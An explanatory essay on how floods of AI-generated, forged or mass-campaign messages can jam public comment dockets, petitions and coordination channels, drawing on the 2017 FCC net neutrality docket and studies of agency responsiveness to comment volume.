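# How floods of AI-generated messages block public decisions, and which defenses work

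## What is a volume attack on a public decision?

Many public decisions begin with collecting messages. A volume attack, or flood, means sending so many messages into a channel that it stops working for its users, whatever the messages say. A channel is any place where a group collects views or coordinates, such as a regulator's comment process for a draft rule, a petition, the sign-in list for a city council hearing, or a hashtag (a searchable label on social media posts) that protesters use to find one another.

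The attacker uses up the group's capacity to handle messages. Somebody has to read the messages, count them, or trust that they come from the named senders, and all of that takes staff, time or some means of checking. Once that capacity is gone, the group can be stuck even though no member has changed their mind.

Floods are older than AI, but easily produced AI text has brought new attention to them. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that many institutions had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions to a number people could handle. Their opening case is *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. As far as the editors could tell, many of the submitters had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI and sent in the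 result. They were apparently trying to sell stories, but the closure also kept human writers from submitting.

### Denial of service

Computer security experts have long known this kind of failure. Suppose a small shop's website runs on a server that can answer 200 requests a second and usually gets 20. Someone then directs thousands of computers to request the front page, 10,000 times a second in all. The server still answers only 200 a second, so a customer's request has about a one in fifty chance of an answer, and most customers give up.

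Security engineers use the term "denial of service" for an attack that makes a system unusable by exhausting its capacity instead of breaking into it. Each request is of a kind the server exists to answer. The owner cannot just refuse all requests, because that would also shut out customers. The owner has to tell customers from attacking machines, using less capacity than answering every request would take.

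A comment docket, the public file of a proposed rule, has the same weakness because officials have limited working hours to go through the comments. If 50,000 differently worded letters arrive and only three contain new data, the officials still have to find those three.

People judge a petition by its number of signatures, so an attacker can add invented ones until the total no longer indicates how many supporters the petition has. Until September 2026, the comment counter on regulations.gov, the federal government's comment portal, had a similar flaw. According to *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026), the site added to its public total whatever number of people a submitter claimed to represent. When Marcum and Haddad tried this on one docket, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day, although nobody had changed their opinion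 and officials had almost nothing extra to read.

With a hashtag, the limit is its readers' attention. Someone looking for the time and place of a meeting may check a few dozen posts before giving up. If those posts are all advertisements or gibberish, hardly anyone finds the announcement, even though it is still online.

### Notice and comment

Dockets come up often in this subject because US law requires agencies to keep them open to everyone and to consider what people submit. Congress set out this procedure, called notice and comment, in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

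An agency that wants to make a rule first publishes a notice of the proposal and the legal authority for it. It then accepts public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Anyone may submit "written data, views, or arguments", in the words of the U.S. Code. After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. There are exceptions, notably for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs.

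The statute does not explicitly require agencies to answer comments. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) recounts how courts came to regard answering serious objections as part of reasoned decision-making. The Supreme Court then held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that the statute itself requires agencies to consider and respond to significant comments. By a common definition, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies may disregard comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document.

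That standard is hard to apply. Levin describes two federal appeals courts that disagreed about the same comment, a land conservancy's warning about a Treasury rule on tax deductions. One court held that Treasury had answered it too cursorily, and the other that it needed no answer at all. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a plan to control air pollution that drifts across state lines, on the ground that the Environmental Protection Agency had not given a reasoned reply to one objection. The four dissenting justices pointed out that only one comment in a voluminous record had raised the objection, and had done so ambiguously. Such cases give officials good reason to read every comment.

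The number of comments, by contrast, has almost no legal weight. According to the Office of the Federal Register's guide, rulemaking is unlike a ballot initiative, and an agency may not base its rule on how many comments support or oppose it. In principle, repetition doesn't create more work for the agency either. Andrew Emery, a consultant who teaches rulemaking to officials, complains in Notice & Comment's *Issue vs. Comment* that lawyers say "comments" when they mean "issues". If the public raises ten significant issues, the agency must answer ten, whether they came in one letter or a million. According to the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), form letters sent in bulk generally have no bearing on later lawsuits.

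Comment counts still matter politically. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026), both former officials who had to answer public comments, note that a high count draws press attention and can act as a rough barometer of support. They also found that Regulations.gov published an average of about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The growth came from a small number of dockets that attract very large, organised responses, not from agencies opening more dockets. Such responses are more common than they used to be, although a docket with more than 100,000 comments is still rare.

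### Campaigns, impostors and two kinds of flooding

Most of those large responses are mass comment campaigns, in which many people submit the same or similar comments at the prompting of an organisation. The practice is lawful if the people are real and consent. In a report that appears in The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*, Steven Balla and colleagues distinguish these campaigns from "malattributed" comments, which carry the names of people who did not submit them, and from comments written by software. The categories overlap in practice, since people can send machine-written letters under their own names. Malattributed comments can also be written by people rather than software.

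Astroturfing means presenting a paid or centrally run campaign as spontaneous public opinion. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Schneier and Sanders give the example of lobbyists who write many letters and pass them off as the views of individuals. The deception is about where the letters came from, so it can occur even if every argument in them is sound.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants in a system that counts identities. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analysed the problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which many computers share work without a central operator. These networks give the same job to several machines so that one faulty machine does little harm, but this protection fails when one machine pretends to be several. Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, the attack is always possible except under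 quite unrealistic assumptions. A petition site that accepts one signature per email address is also vulnerable, because one person can hold many addresses.

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, distinguish quantitative flooding, a surge in the number of submissions, from qualitative flooding, a surge in their length or complexity. In the German social courts they describe, some filings ran to more than 4,000 pages. A cap on the number of submissions per person does little about filings that long. They use "flooding" to mean strain on a service, whatever the intent, and most of the surges they collected came from ordinary people acting in good faith.

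A flood resembles persuasion, disinformation and ordinary mobilisation, but differs from each. Persuasion needs a reader, whereas a flood can work even if nobody reads it. Disinformation is false content that its sender wants people to believe, but a flood can consist of true statements or nonsense. Ordinary mobilisation looks most like a flood from the outside because it also produces many messages. But its organisers have recruited real people, so the number of messages is genuine evidence of how many. Actual operations often mix these activities. A company that fakes letters against a rule wants officials to believe something false about public opinion, and it also ruins the docket as a record of that opinion.

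### Four hard examples

When an advocacy group asks its members to write to an agency, and 100,000 of them agree to send the same letter under their own names, that is not a volume attack. Software can easily group identical letters, and the agency has to answer each significant issue they raise only once. The *Commenter's Checklist* on regulations.gov treats form letters as a normal practice of industry associations, unions and conservation groups, and warns only that one well-supported comment may count for more than a thousand of them.

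Advocates have had to defend this kind of participation. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, was drafting recommendations on mass comments. Free Press, a media-policy group, welcomed the draft's attempt to separate real comments from fake ones, but worried that it might still disparage genuine mass comments as disruptive. An essay from the Center for Progressive Reform, a policy organisation, describes the more than 4 million comments on the 2014 Clean Power Plan as both a sign that the public is eager to take part and a serious management challenge. But a heavy workload from sincere commenters is much less serious than a docket that has stopped working.

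An organiser can also openly urge citizens to fill a docket so that the agency will have to answer them. In *How to Legally Sabotage Administrative Deregulation*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer Human Consequences (2026) told readers to flood dockets with personal accounts of harm, called each one a "legal landmine" for the agency, and offered a chatbot prompt for writing them. The participants are real, they consent, and the law invites them to comment, so only the intent looks like an attacker's.

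The legal theory is also shakier than the post suggests. According to Emery, thousands of people who describe the same harm have raised one issue, which one answer can settle. Their varied wording still adds reading, because software cannot group letters that differ. Whether the campaign is a volume attack therefore depends on what holds up the agency. If the agency has to stop because a commenter found a flaw in its reasoning, notice and comment has done its job, even if the commenter is hostile. If it stalls because its staff cannot get through 80,000 variations on one complaint, the organisers have carried out a volume attack, even though they acted openly and with everyone's consent. Well-funded interest groups can use the tactic too. Levin cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that they can bombard an agency with comments for strategic advantage.

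In another case, thousands of people who don't know one another each ask a chatbot to help them object to a rule, and each sends the result. These letters may be the hardest of all for officials to handle, since they are long and fluent and no two are alike. But this is a surge, not an attack, because each person sent one letter and meant it. Web engineers know the equivalent, in which a popular news site links to a small page and the crowd of visitors knocks it offline. A defense that turned the letter writers away would shut them out of the decision, just as an attack does. Schneier and Sanders regard such help from chatbots as a gain for democracy, since the rich have always been able to hire writers.

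Finally, a firm writes 20,000 letters and signs them with the names of real people who never agreed, as some Southern Californians say happened to them in a 2025 campaign against air-quality rules. The agency might well manage to read them all, since it has handled larger dockets, but the forgeries distort its count of opinions and make the letters hard to trust. Once officials discover that some signatories wrote nothing, they have reason to doubt even the genuine letters, and checking means contacting people one by one. If nobody discovers the forgeries, the docket appears to work perfectly, but its record of who said what is false. This is a volume attack partly because of the number of letters. Ten forged letters would still be fraud, but they would not make the whole docket unreliable.

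If the firm in that example had first asked all 20,000 people and they had agreed, the letters would not be forgeries. They would be a mass comment campaign, or astroturfing if the firm hid its own part in it. The officials would receive the same letters with the same names in either case, so they could tell the two apart only by asking the signatories or the firm.

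## How can a flood block a decision without persuading anyone?

A flood can block a decision in four ways. It can take up all the readers' time (exhaustion), hide genuine messages among fake ones (burial), leave people unsure whether others would act alongside them (lost common knowledge), or make a high message count poor evidence of what the public wants (discredit). Exhaustion and burial depend on how much people can read, while lost common knowledge and discredit depend on whether people believe the senders are real, so those two can do damage even when there is little to read.

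### Exhaustion

A backlog grows whenever messages arrive faster than people can read them:

backlog after t days = t × (arrivals per day − messages read per day)

As a hypothetical example, a council clerk who spends two minutes on each email and reads for eight hours a day can get through 240. If 300 arrive each day, she falls behind by 60 a day, and after 30 working days she has 1,800 unread emails, or seven and a half days of work. If someone sends 20,000 emails over a weekend, she needs about 667 hours to read them, which is nearly 17 working weeks, and ordinary mail keeps arriving in the meantime. Ten clerks could clear the 20,000 in under two weeks, but the council may not have ten to spare.

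Longer messages have the same effect as more messages. If the usual 230 emails a day start taking six minutes each, the clerk can handle only 80 and falls behind by 150 a day, although no more people are writing. The qualitative flooding that Schmitz and colleagues described in public services works this way.

Even a short letter takes longer to write by hand than to read, which used to protect clerks from floods of messages. Software removes that protection. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, argued that as the cost of producing and sending information falls, the human receivers become the main bottleneck. By this argument, raising the cost of sending messages moves screening back to the senders, who already know what their messages contain.

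A flood of messages can block a decision by exhausting officials only if they have to read everything before deciding. US agencies nearly have to, because they must answer significant comments. A flood can therefore delay a rule, which benefits anyone who prefers the status quo. Legislators have no duty to answer comments, so they can stop reading.

### Burial

Officials who stop reading early will miss some genuine messages. Suppose they read k messages, picked at random from N genuine ones and A fake ones. Then

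chance that they read a given genuine message = k / (N + A)

In another example with invented numbers, if an office can read 250 messages and receives 500 genuine ones, each has a 50% chance of being read. If 20,000 fakes also arrive, that chance falls to 1.2%, and the office will read about six genuine messages instead of 250.

The office in this example is more likely to see an argument if several people make it. Before the flood, if ten people make the same point separately, the office is almost certain to see it at least once. Afterwards, the chance is only about 12%. The office is even more likely to miss an objection that appears in a single comment, like the one that halted the air pollution plan in *Ohio v. EPA*.

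The formula treats k, the number of messages staff open, as fixed, which probably understates the harm. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) models junk mail and telemarketing with a reader who chooses how many messages to open, and who stops when she expects the next one not to be worth the effort. When the average message gets worse, she opens fewer. In the flooded office, only one message in 41 is genuine. If the staff get discouraged and open 50 messages instead of 250, the chance that any given genuine message is opened falls further, to about 0.24%.

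The flood also reduces N, because some people don't write when their messages are unlikely to be read. In Anderson and de Palma's model, a sender writes only if the payoff from being read, multiplied by the chance of being read, covers the cost of writing. Someone who would spend an evening on a letter with a one in two chance of being read may not do so if the chance is one in eighty. The model is about firms with something to sell, though, and citizens sometimes write just to put their view on record.

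Officials open letters from names they recognise rather than picking messages at random. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect something similar on social media, where users and ranking algorithms may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame as feeds fill with AI-written posts. If this forecast is right, a flood of messages mostly hurts people nobody has heard of, while officials will still read what a trade association's lawyers send.

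### Lost common knowledge

Many joint actions need no official. Neighbours who want to march, strike or fill a meeting hall must each decide whether to turn up, and most would rather stay home than be one of a handful. The sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978).

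People can each know that enough others are willing to act and still hold back. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe gives the example of two colleagues on a packed bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each wants to go, but only if the other does. Even if both heard the shout, a colleague who can't tell whether the other heard it will stay on the bus. If she sees that he heard it but doubts that he knows she did, she still has reason to stay, because he may stay. They lack common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Chwe argues that rallies and public ceremonies matter largely because they create common knowledge, since everyone there can see that the others are there too.

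Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999) describes four people who will each join a protest if at least three of the four do, counting themselves. Each knows the thresholds of only the people they talk to.

If the four are arranged in a square, Ann talks to Bob and Dee but not to Cal, who is opposite. Counting herself, Ann knows of three willing people, which is all she needs. But for all she knows, Cal would never join. In that case Bob, who talks to Ann and Cal but not to Dee, could be sure of only two participants and would stay home. So Ann can't rely on Bob. The others reason the same way about their own neighbours, and nobody goes.

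Suppose instead that Ann, Bob and Cal all talk to one another, while Dee talks to just one of them. Ann, Bob and Cal know each other's thresholds, and each knows that the others know them, so all three go and Dee stays home. The number of willing people and the number of conversations are the same as in the square.

Fake accounts can destroy this kind of assurance. Ann may no longer be sure that the person writing to her as Bob is Bob, or that Bob believes she is Ann.

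How sure people need to be depends on what they stand to gain and lose. Suppose that joining a successful march is worth b to someone and turning up to a failed one costs her c. She should go if

p ≥ c / (b + c)

where p is the chance that enough others come. Take some invented numbers. For each of 1,000 neighbours, failure is three times as bad as success is good, so each needs to be 75% sure. The march succeeds if 500 people come. A trusted public list with all 1,000 names on it makes everyone 95% sure, and everyone goes. Then 9,000 made-up names appear on the list and nobody can tell which are real. A neighbour who now thinks every turnout from zero to 1,000 equally likely gives the march a 50% chance of reaching 500. She stays home, and so do the rest, although all 1,000 still want to march.

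A version of her belief, extreme as it may look, appears in the economic theory of "global games". In these models, each person has a slightly inaccurate private impression of the situation, such as how unpopular a mayor is, and has to guess how others will act on theirs. As the inaccuracies shrink, the person who is exactly undecided about taking part comes to regard every level of participation as equally likely.

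Private messages are a poor substitute for the list. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism survives its crises, uses a result from game theory that people never become sure enough of each other to take a risky joint action, however many confirmations they exchange privately. A precise public signal gives them that assurance. One of the paper's historical examples is the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany. A crowd in a square is much harder to fake than a list of names, so a flood should do the most damage to groups that cannot meet in person.

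Real people don't seem to think through endless layers of "I know that she knows", an objection that Chwe takes up. Some of the best evidence on his side is that popular television shows seem able to charge advertisers more per viewer, and that the firms paying this premium tend to sell things people want more when others want them too. In *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge*, Chwe also mentions a soap opera that seemed to be effective only when each listener knew that others had heard it.

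### Shared knowledge in democracies

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security technologist Bruce Schneier applied this reasoning to whole countries. Their *Common-Knowledge Attacks on Democracy* (2018) treats a political system as an information system that attackers can disrupt, much as they would a computer network. In a shorter essay, *Information Attacks on Democracies* (2018), they distinguish common political knowledge, which people broadly agree on, from contested political knowledge, which they disagree about.

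Democracies and autocracies need opposite things to be common knowledge. In a stable democracy, people argue over policy and don't know who will govern in ten years, but they broadly agree on how elections work, which parties and groups exist, and what each stands for. In a stable autocracy, everyone knows who is in charge, and the ruler benefits if nobody can tell how much support any rival has. Farrell and Schneier give the example of Tunisia before the Arab Spring. The government made everyone support it in public, so citizens could not tell how many others hated it until Facebook made this easier to find out.

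On this account, a government such as China's can protect itself by drowning out talk among its opponents, which keeps them from finding one another. The same confusion harms a democracy, because parties, unions and residents' groups need to find one another for politics to work, and they can't if people lose track of who is real.

In a later essay, *Defending Democracies Against Information Attacks* (2019), Farrell and Schneier distinguish two kinds of attack. Flooding attacks confuse citizens about what other citizens believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. Confidence attacks undermine trust in the institutions that add up what citizens want, such as elections, the census and public comment processes. One of their examples is Guccifer 2.0, an online persona attributed to Russian military intelligence, which suggested just before the 2016 US presidential vote that the Democrats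 had compromised the electoral system.

Farrell and Schneier consider confidence attacks the more serious kind, on the historical grounds that democracies can probably survive some disinformation about citizens' beliefs better than attacks on the institutions that count them. This may be because a trusted election can correct a mistaken idea of what the public wants, but nothing similar can correct a loss of trust in elections. However, they offer their view as a judgement, without comparing cases, and they rank comment processes below voting and the census in importance. The public loses a way to be heard if people stop trusting a comment docket, but that is much less serious than people refusing to accept a change of government, which could happen if they stopped trusting elections.

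### Discredit

A high message count is evidence of public opposition only if it is more likely when the public is opposed than when it isn't. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a docket draws many hostile comments 80% of the time when the public opposes a rule and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Many hostile comments are then 8 times as likely if the public opposes the rule, so an official who began at even odds would become 89% sure that the public is opposed after seeing them.

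Now suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody floods the docket whatever the public thinks, and that a flood always produces a large count. The chance of a large count becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90 if the public is opposed

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is not

The ratio falls to about 1.6, and the same official ends up only 62% sure. Better data from genuine commenters can't fix this, because if f is the chance of a flood, the ratio can never exceed 1/f. With f at one half, even an otherwise perfect count has a ratio of at most 2. The ratio is lower still if attackers mostly flood dockets where genuine opposition is missing. With a 30% chance of a flood when the public is opposed and 70% when it isn't, the ratio is about 1.2.

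A large comment count can be discredited even when no flood takes place. If an official discounts the count because a flood could have produced it, 300,000 real objectors lose most of their influence. A small count keeps its full value as evidence, because a flood would have made it large, so discredit hurts big popular movements most. Farrell and Schneier make a similar point about the 2017 net neutrality docket. They say the fake comments made officials less likely to treat apparently genuine ones as useful evidence.

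The best measurement of this kind of loss comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs and send a short written proposal. Before AI writing tools spread, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort and predicted who would finish the job, so employers had good reason to value it. Once software could do the tailoring, it no longer predicted success, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

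Galdin and Silbert then used their model of the earlier market to simulate hiring with no such signals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This didn't require anyone to attack the site. The study covers job proposals rather than petitions, and measures the quality of messages rather than their number, but the same logic applies to a letter to an agency, which used to show that someone cared enough to write it.

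When messages are discredited, people also have an excuse to ignore genuine critics. Schroeder and colleagues warn that false accusations of being a bot can discredit real users. Farrell and Schneier worry that exaggerated alarms about the vulnerability of public institutions will damage the confidence they are meant to protect, and they want any warning to come with a fix that the public can see and understand. In the formula, an exaggerated warning raises people's estimate of f when the real risk hasn't changed.

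### Does anyone change their mind?

A flood can change people's beliefs about each other while leaving their opinions on the issue alone. This happens when common knowledge breaks down or a count loses credibility. The 1,000 neighbours want the march as much as before, but they have changed their minds about how many others will come. Exhaustion and burial need no change of belief, because the clerk runs out of hours.

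In *We're getting the social media crisis wrong* (2025), Farrell argues that social media's main political effect is to change what people think others believe, and that it only rarely changes their own beliefs. He asks readers to treat this argument sceptically, since it rests on his own reading of social theory.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study in which people became more willing to act collectively after seeing accurate charts of how opinion was distributed. The paper interprets such tools as correcting mistaken ideas about others without persuading anyone. If so, destroying accurate information about others should make people less willing to act. But the charts also increased agreement between supporters of different parties, so some people's own opinions may have changed too.

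Floods may also persuade people directly. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) simulated discussions and found that adding 80 opposing AI agents raised the share of participants against abortion by 12.5% and against capitalism by 33.2%. The participants were language models, so the results may reveal little about voters. Schroeder and colleagues also expect people to follow an apparent majority more readily than evidence. But in their review of Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

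### Deception or jamming?

An official who reads 20,000 fake letters, believes them and drops the rule has changed her mind and now holds a false belief about the public. A critic could fairly call this ordinary deception, which has nothing to do with jamming a channel (making it unusable).

The critic is right about that official, and exposure is a good way to tell deception from a jam. If everyone learned that the letters were fake, the deception would end, but a jam would continue because the clerk would still have to find the real emails among 20,000 others, and the neighbours would still not know which names on the list were real. Farrell and Schneier make nearly the same distinction in *Democracy's Dilemma* (2019), arguing that awareness of the problem defends against attempts to misrepresent public opinion, but not against attempts to destroy confidence in public commenting as a whole.

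The same fake letters can deceive one official and make another doubt real opposition. In the example above, an official who suspects nothing is 89% sure of public opposition after a large count, while a wary one is 62% sure. The first is misled if the count is fake, and the second gives the opposition too little weight if it is real. A company that invents opposition to a rule needs a trusting official, but a company that faces real opposition benefits from a suspicious one, and may not mind if someone discovers a few fakes. Schroeder and colleagues likewise note that some attackers may welcome exposure, because it can cause as much confusion as a successful deception.

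The word "astroturfing" comes from an early case of an official distrusting the messages he received. According to *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026), Senator Lloyd Bentsen received many letters in 1985 opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol. He dismissed them as "generated mail" and said that a Texan could tell grass roots from Astroturf. It is unclear whether the alcohol lobby wrote and posted the letters itself or got citizens to sign them. If some signatories meant what they had signed, Bentsen's suspicion led him to dismiss sincere objections.

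## What did the 2017 net neutrality comments show?

The best-documented flood of a US docket took place before generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and internet companies, invited comments on its proposal to repeal the Obama-era net neutrality rules. These rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record, and repealed the rules that December.

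In May 2021, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, published the findings of an investigation into the docket. Her office judged nearly 18 million of the comments to be fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

| Who sent the fake comments | Number | Share of the whole docket | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign funded by the broadband industry | over 8.5 million | about 39% | Repeal the rules |
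| One 19-year-old in California | over 7.7 million | about 35% | Keep the rules |
| Unknown | over 1.6 million | about 7% | Keep the rules |

The investigators classed more than four-fifths of the comments as fake, leaving roughly 4 million. Slightly more than half of the fakes supported net neutrality, although the industry's part made the headlines.

### What the industry paid for

The industry's money came through Broadband for America, whose members include AT&T and Comcast. The group spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents for each of the 8.5 million comments. If that budget also covered the half a million fake letters sent to Congress, it paid about 47 cents a message.

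The organisers were supposed to get real supporters for this money. They hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. According to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*, nearly 80% of the comments were to come from "co-registration", in which a website offers people a reward for their personal information. An invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality ran alongside rewards ranging from discounted children's movies to free trials of male enhancement products. Online advertisements were to bring in the rest of the comments. If people had accepted the invitation, their comments would have been genuine, although the organisers hid the industry's involvement.

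Instead, the lead generators copied names and addresses they already held and told the organisers that these people had agreed. One company used records stolen in a data breach and posted online. A comment urging repeal carried the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier. Fluent, one of three firms that agreed to penalties in 2021, was responsible for about 4.8 million of the comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

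The firms paid 49 cents to recruit a person, and forging one must have cost them much less. The 19-year-old student's case is a better guide to the cost of forgery. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the student used automated software and fake names. At 49 cents each, 7.7 million comments would have cost about $3.8 million.

James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law, but it criticised the organisers for ignoring red flags. The three firms that settled in 2021 had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns, which produced over a million comments for federal rulemakings and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions. Some of the people named in those comments and signatures may not have agreed to take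 part.

### How template text gave fakes away

Outsiders had spotted some of the forgeries long before 2021. Three weeks before the FCC voted, the data scientist Jeff Kao published an analysis of the docket's text, *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017). He identified at least 1.3 million fake comments that came from a single template.

As in a mail merge, software filled the gaps in a template letter, in this case with synonyms. For example, the invented sentence "I (urge, ask, implore) the FCC to (repeal, undo, reverse) these (harmful, burdensome) rules" has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions, and the number grows quickly as the letter gets longer. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) describes one template with 13 gaps, each with two to six options, which can produce 419,904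 different letters.

A program that looks only for identical letters would treat nearly all of these as separate. Kao used natural language processing, software that analyses ordinary text, to group letters with similar content. The Stranger reported that every comment in the largest pro-repeal group was unique, but that tone and meaning hardly varied. The pattern is easy to see when the letters are side by side, because the same few synonyms keep appearing in the same places and the points come in the same order, which would not happen if a million people had written independently.

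Similar text does not prove forgery, though. Kao found that more than 17 million comments were duplicates or close to it, but according to Fortune (2017), he thought many came from legitimate campaigns that had supplied wording to real people. The 1.3 million stood out because someone had tried to make copies look like originals, which an honest campaign has little reason to do. According to Engadget's *Over 1.3 million anti-net neutrality FCC comments are likely fakes* (2017), only about 800,000 comments appeared to be truly original, and over 99% of those favoured keeping the rules.

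Kao correctly suspected that there were many more fakes. The 1.3 million he found are about 15% of the number that James's office later traced to the industry's campaign. Finding forgeries that copy one letter requires asking the people whose names are on them. Startup Policy Lab contacted a random sample of 450,000 commenters. According to Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies* (2017), 88% of those who replied about a pro-repeal comment said they had not sent it, compared with 4% of those who replied about a comment supporting net neutrality.

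The 4% seems inconsistent with the attorney general's finding that over 9 million fake comments supported net neutrality. This is probably because the student had made up names, and invented people don't answer surveys. The industry's contractors had mostly used the names of real people, who could reply and complain. Neither the text of the comments nor the survey would have revealed the full scale of the fraud, but James's office had internal documents from the campaign.

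### What did the flood change?

The FCC received comments from April to October and voted in December, so the flood did not stop it from deciding. Of the four ways a flood can block a decision, exhaustion therefore fits this case least.

There is only weak evidence for the attorney general's claim that the industry's campaign contributed to the end of net neutrality. The FCC was already proposing repeal when it opened the docket, and its chairman, Ajit Pai, was on the industry's side. According to its own documents, the industry had the more modest aim of giving Pai "volume and intellectual cover". One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that Pai could then "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". The comments may have made it easier for Pai to defend a decision he already favoured, but nobody has shown that the vote would have gone differently without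 them.

Farrell and Schneier's claim that the fakes made officials take genuine comments less seriously is also plausible and equally hard to test. The FCC acted against the position of nearly all the original comments, but an agency isn't supposed to decide by counting comments, so it could have done the same without the fakes. Measuring their effect would require knowing how much weight the FCC would otherwise have given to genuine opposition, which may have been very little.

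The harm to the record is much better established. Four out of five comments were fake, with fakes on both sides, so the total was almost useless as a measure of public opinion. People found their own names, or a dead parent's, under views they had never expressed. The FCC also refused to cooperate with fraud investigations, as Engadget reported in November 2017. Kao's analysis and the survey were both public by the day of the vote, but the commission still voted without establishing which comments were real.

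### Does volume move agencies at all?

Flooding a docket to sway an agency would be a waste of money if the agency ignored the number of comments. The closest study of whether agencies do is *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022), which examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 2012 and 2017. It compared the campaigns with other comments by how often the EPA referred to them in its published responses and by whether the final rule changed as the commenters had asked.

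The EPA mentioned the campaigns but cited them less than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match what commenters wanted, especially commenters in the campaigns. The researchers concluded that legal duties influence the agency more than politics does, since form letters contain little of the "relevant matter" that an agency must consider.

A co-author's account of an earlier version, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019), compares 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organisations. The EPA acknowledged about 80% of each, but on average it referred to an organisation's comment 14 times and to a campaign three times. The team then checked each request against the final rule on five points, including who and what the rule covered and when it took effect. Organisations' requests matched changes in the final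 rule 42% of the time, compared with 26% for campaigns' requests.

A match does not show that the comment caused the change. Campaigns mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, which may be easier to grant. Many campaigns also want no change. In Brookings' *More than spam?*, an analysis of EPA proposals from 2007 to 2014, 57% of campaigns supported the agency's position. A study that looks for changes is poorly suited to detecting whether such campaigns helped the agency keep its position.

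The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord raises a different objection in *Chapter 3 Policy Influence*, part of a longer study of public pressure on agencies. He points out that a group such as the Sierra Club sends both a long comment from its lawyers and thousands of form letters from its supporters. Comparing the two is misleading if the letters are meant to add political weight to the lawyers' arguments. He therefore studied whole coalitions, coding by hand whether each got what it wanted in a random sample of rules.

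Judge-Lord still found little evidence that mass campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. Campaigns may help indirectly, because members of Congress were more likely to get involved when groups mobilised the public, and coalitions with more legislators behind them did better. But public interest groups run most of the campaigns, and legislators sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. He also warns that groups may choose when to campaign based on how they expect to fare, which could hide a real effect.

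His work on environmental justice, which concerns how pollution and other burdens fall on different communities, points the other way. *Chapter 4 The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* compares draft and final documents from 40 agencies, using 42 million comments. Agencies were more likely to change their texts on environmental justice when more people raised it, even after he allowed for the overall level of public attention. Part of the effect, though, is agencies adding a discussion of the issue, which is a smaller concession than changing what a factory must do. *Chapter 5 Conclusion* reports that where the draft already discussed environmental justice, rules with more comments were less likely to change.

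In a newer test, *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used language models to match 70,075 comments from 36 EPA rulemakings to the individual legal duties they discussed, such as deadlines or pollution limits. The EPA revised 69% of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. Volume may not explain this gap, because contentious rulemakings may attract more comments and also undergo more revision. Between duties in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed a duty also made no clear difference. Most of the revisions were to duties that no comment had mentioned.

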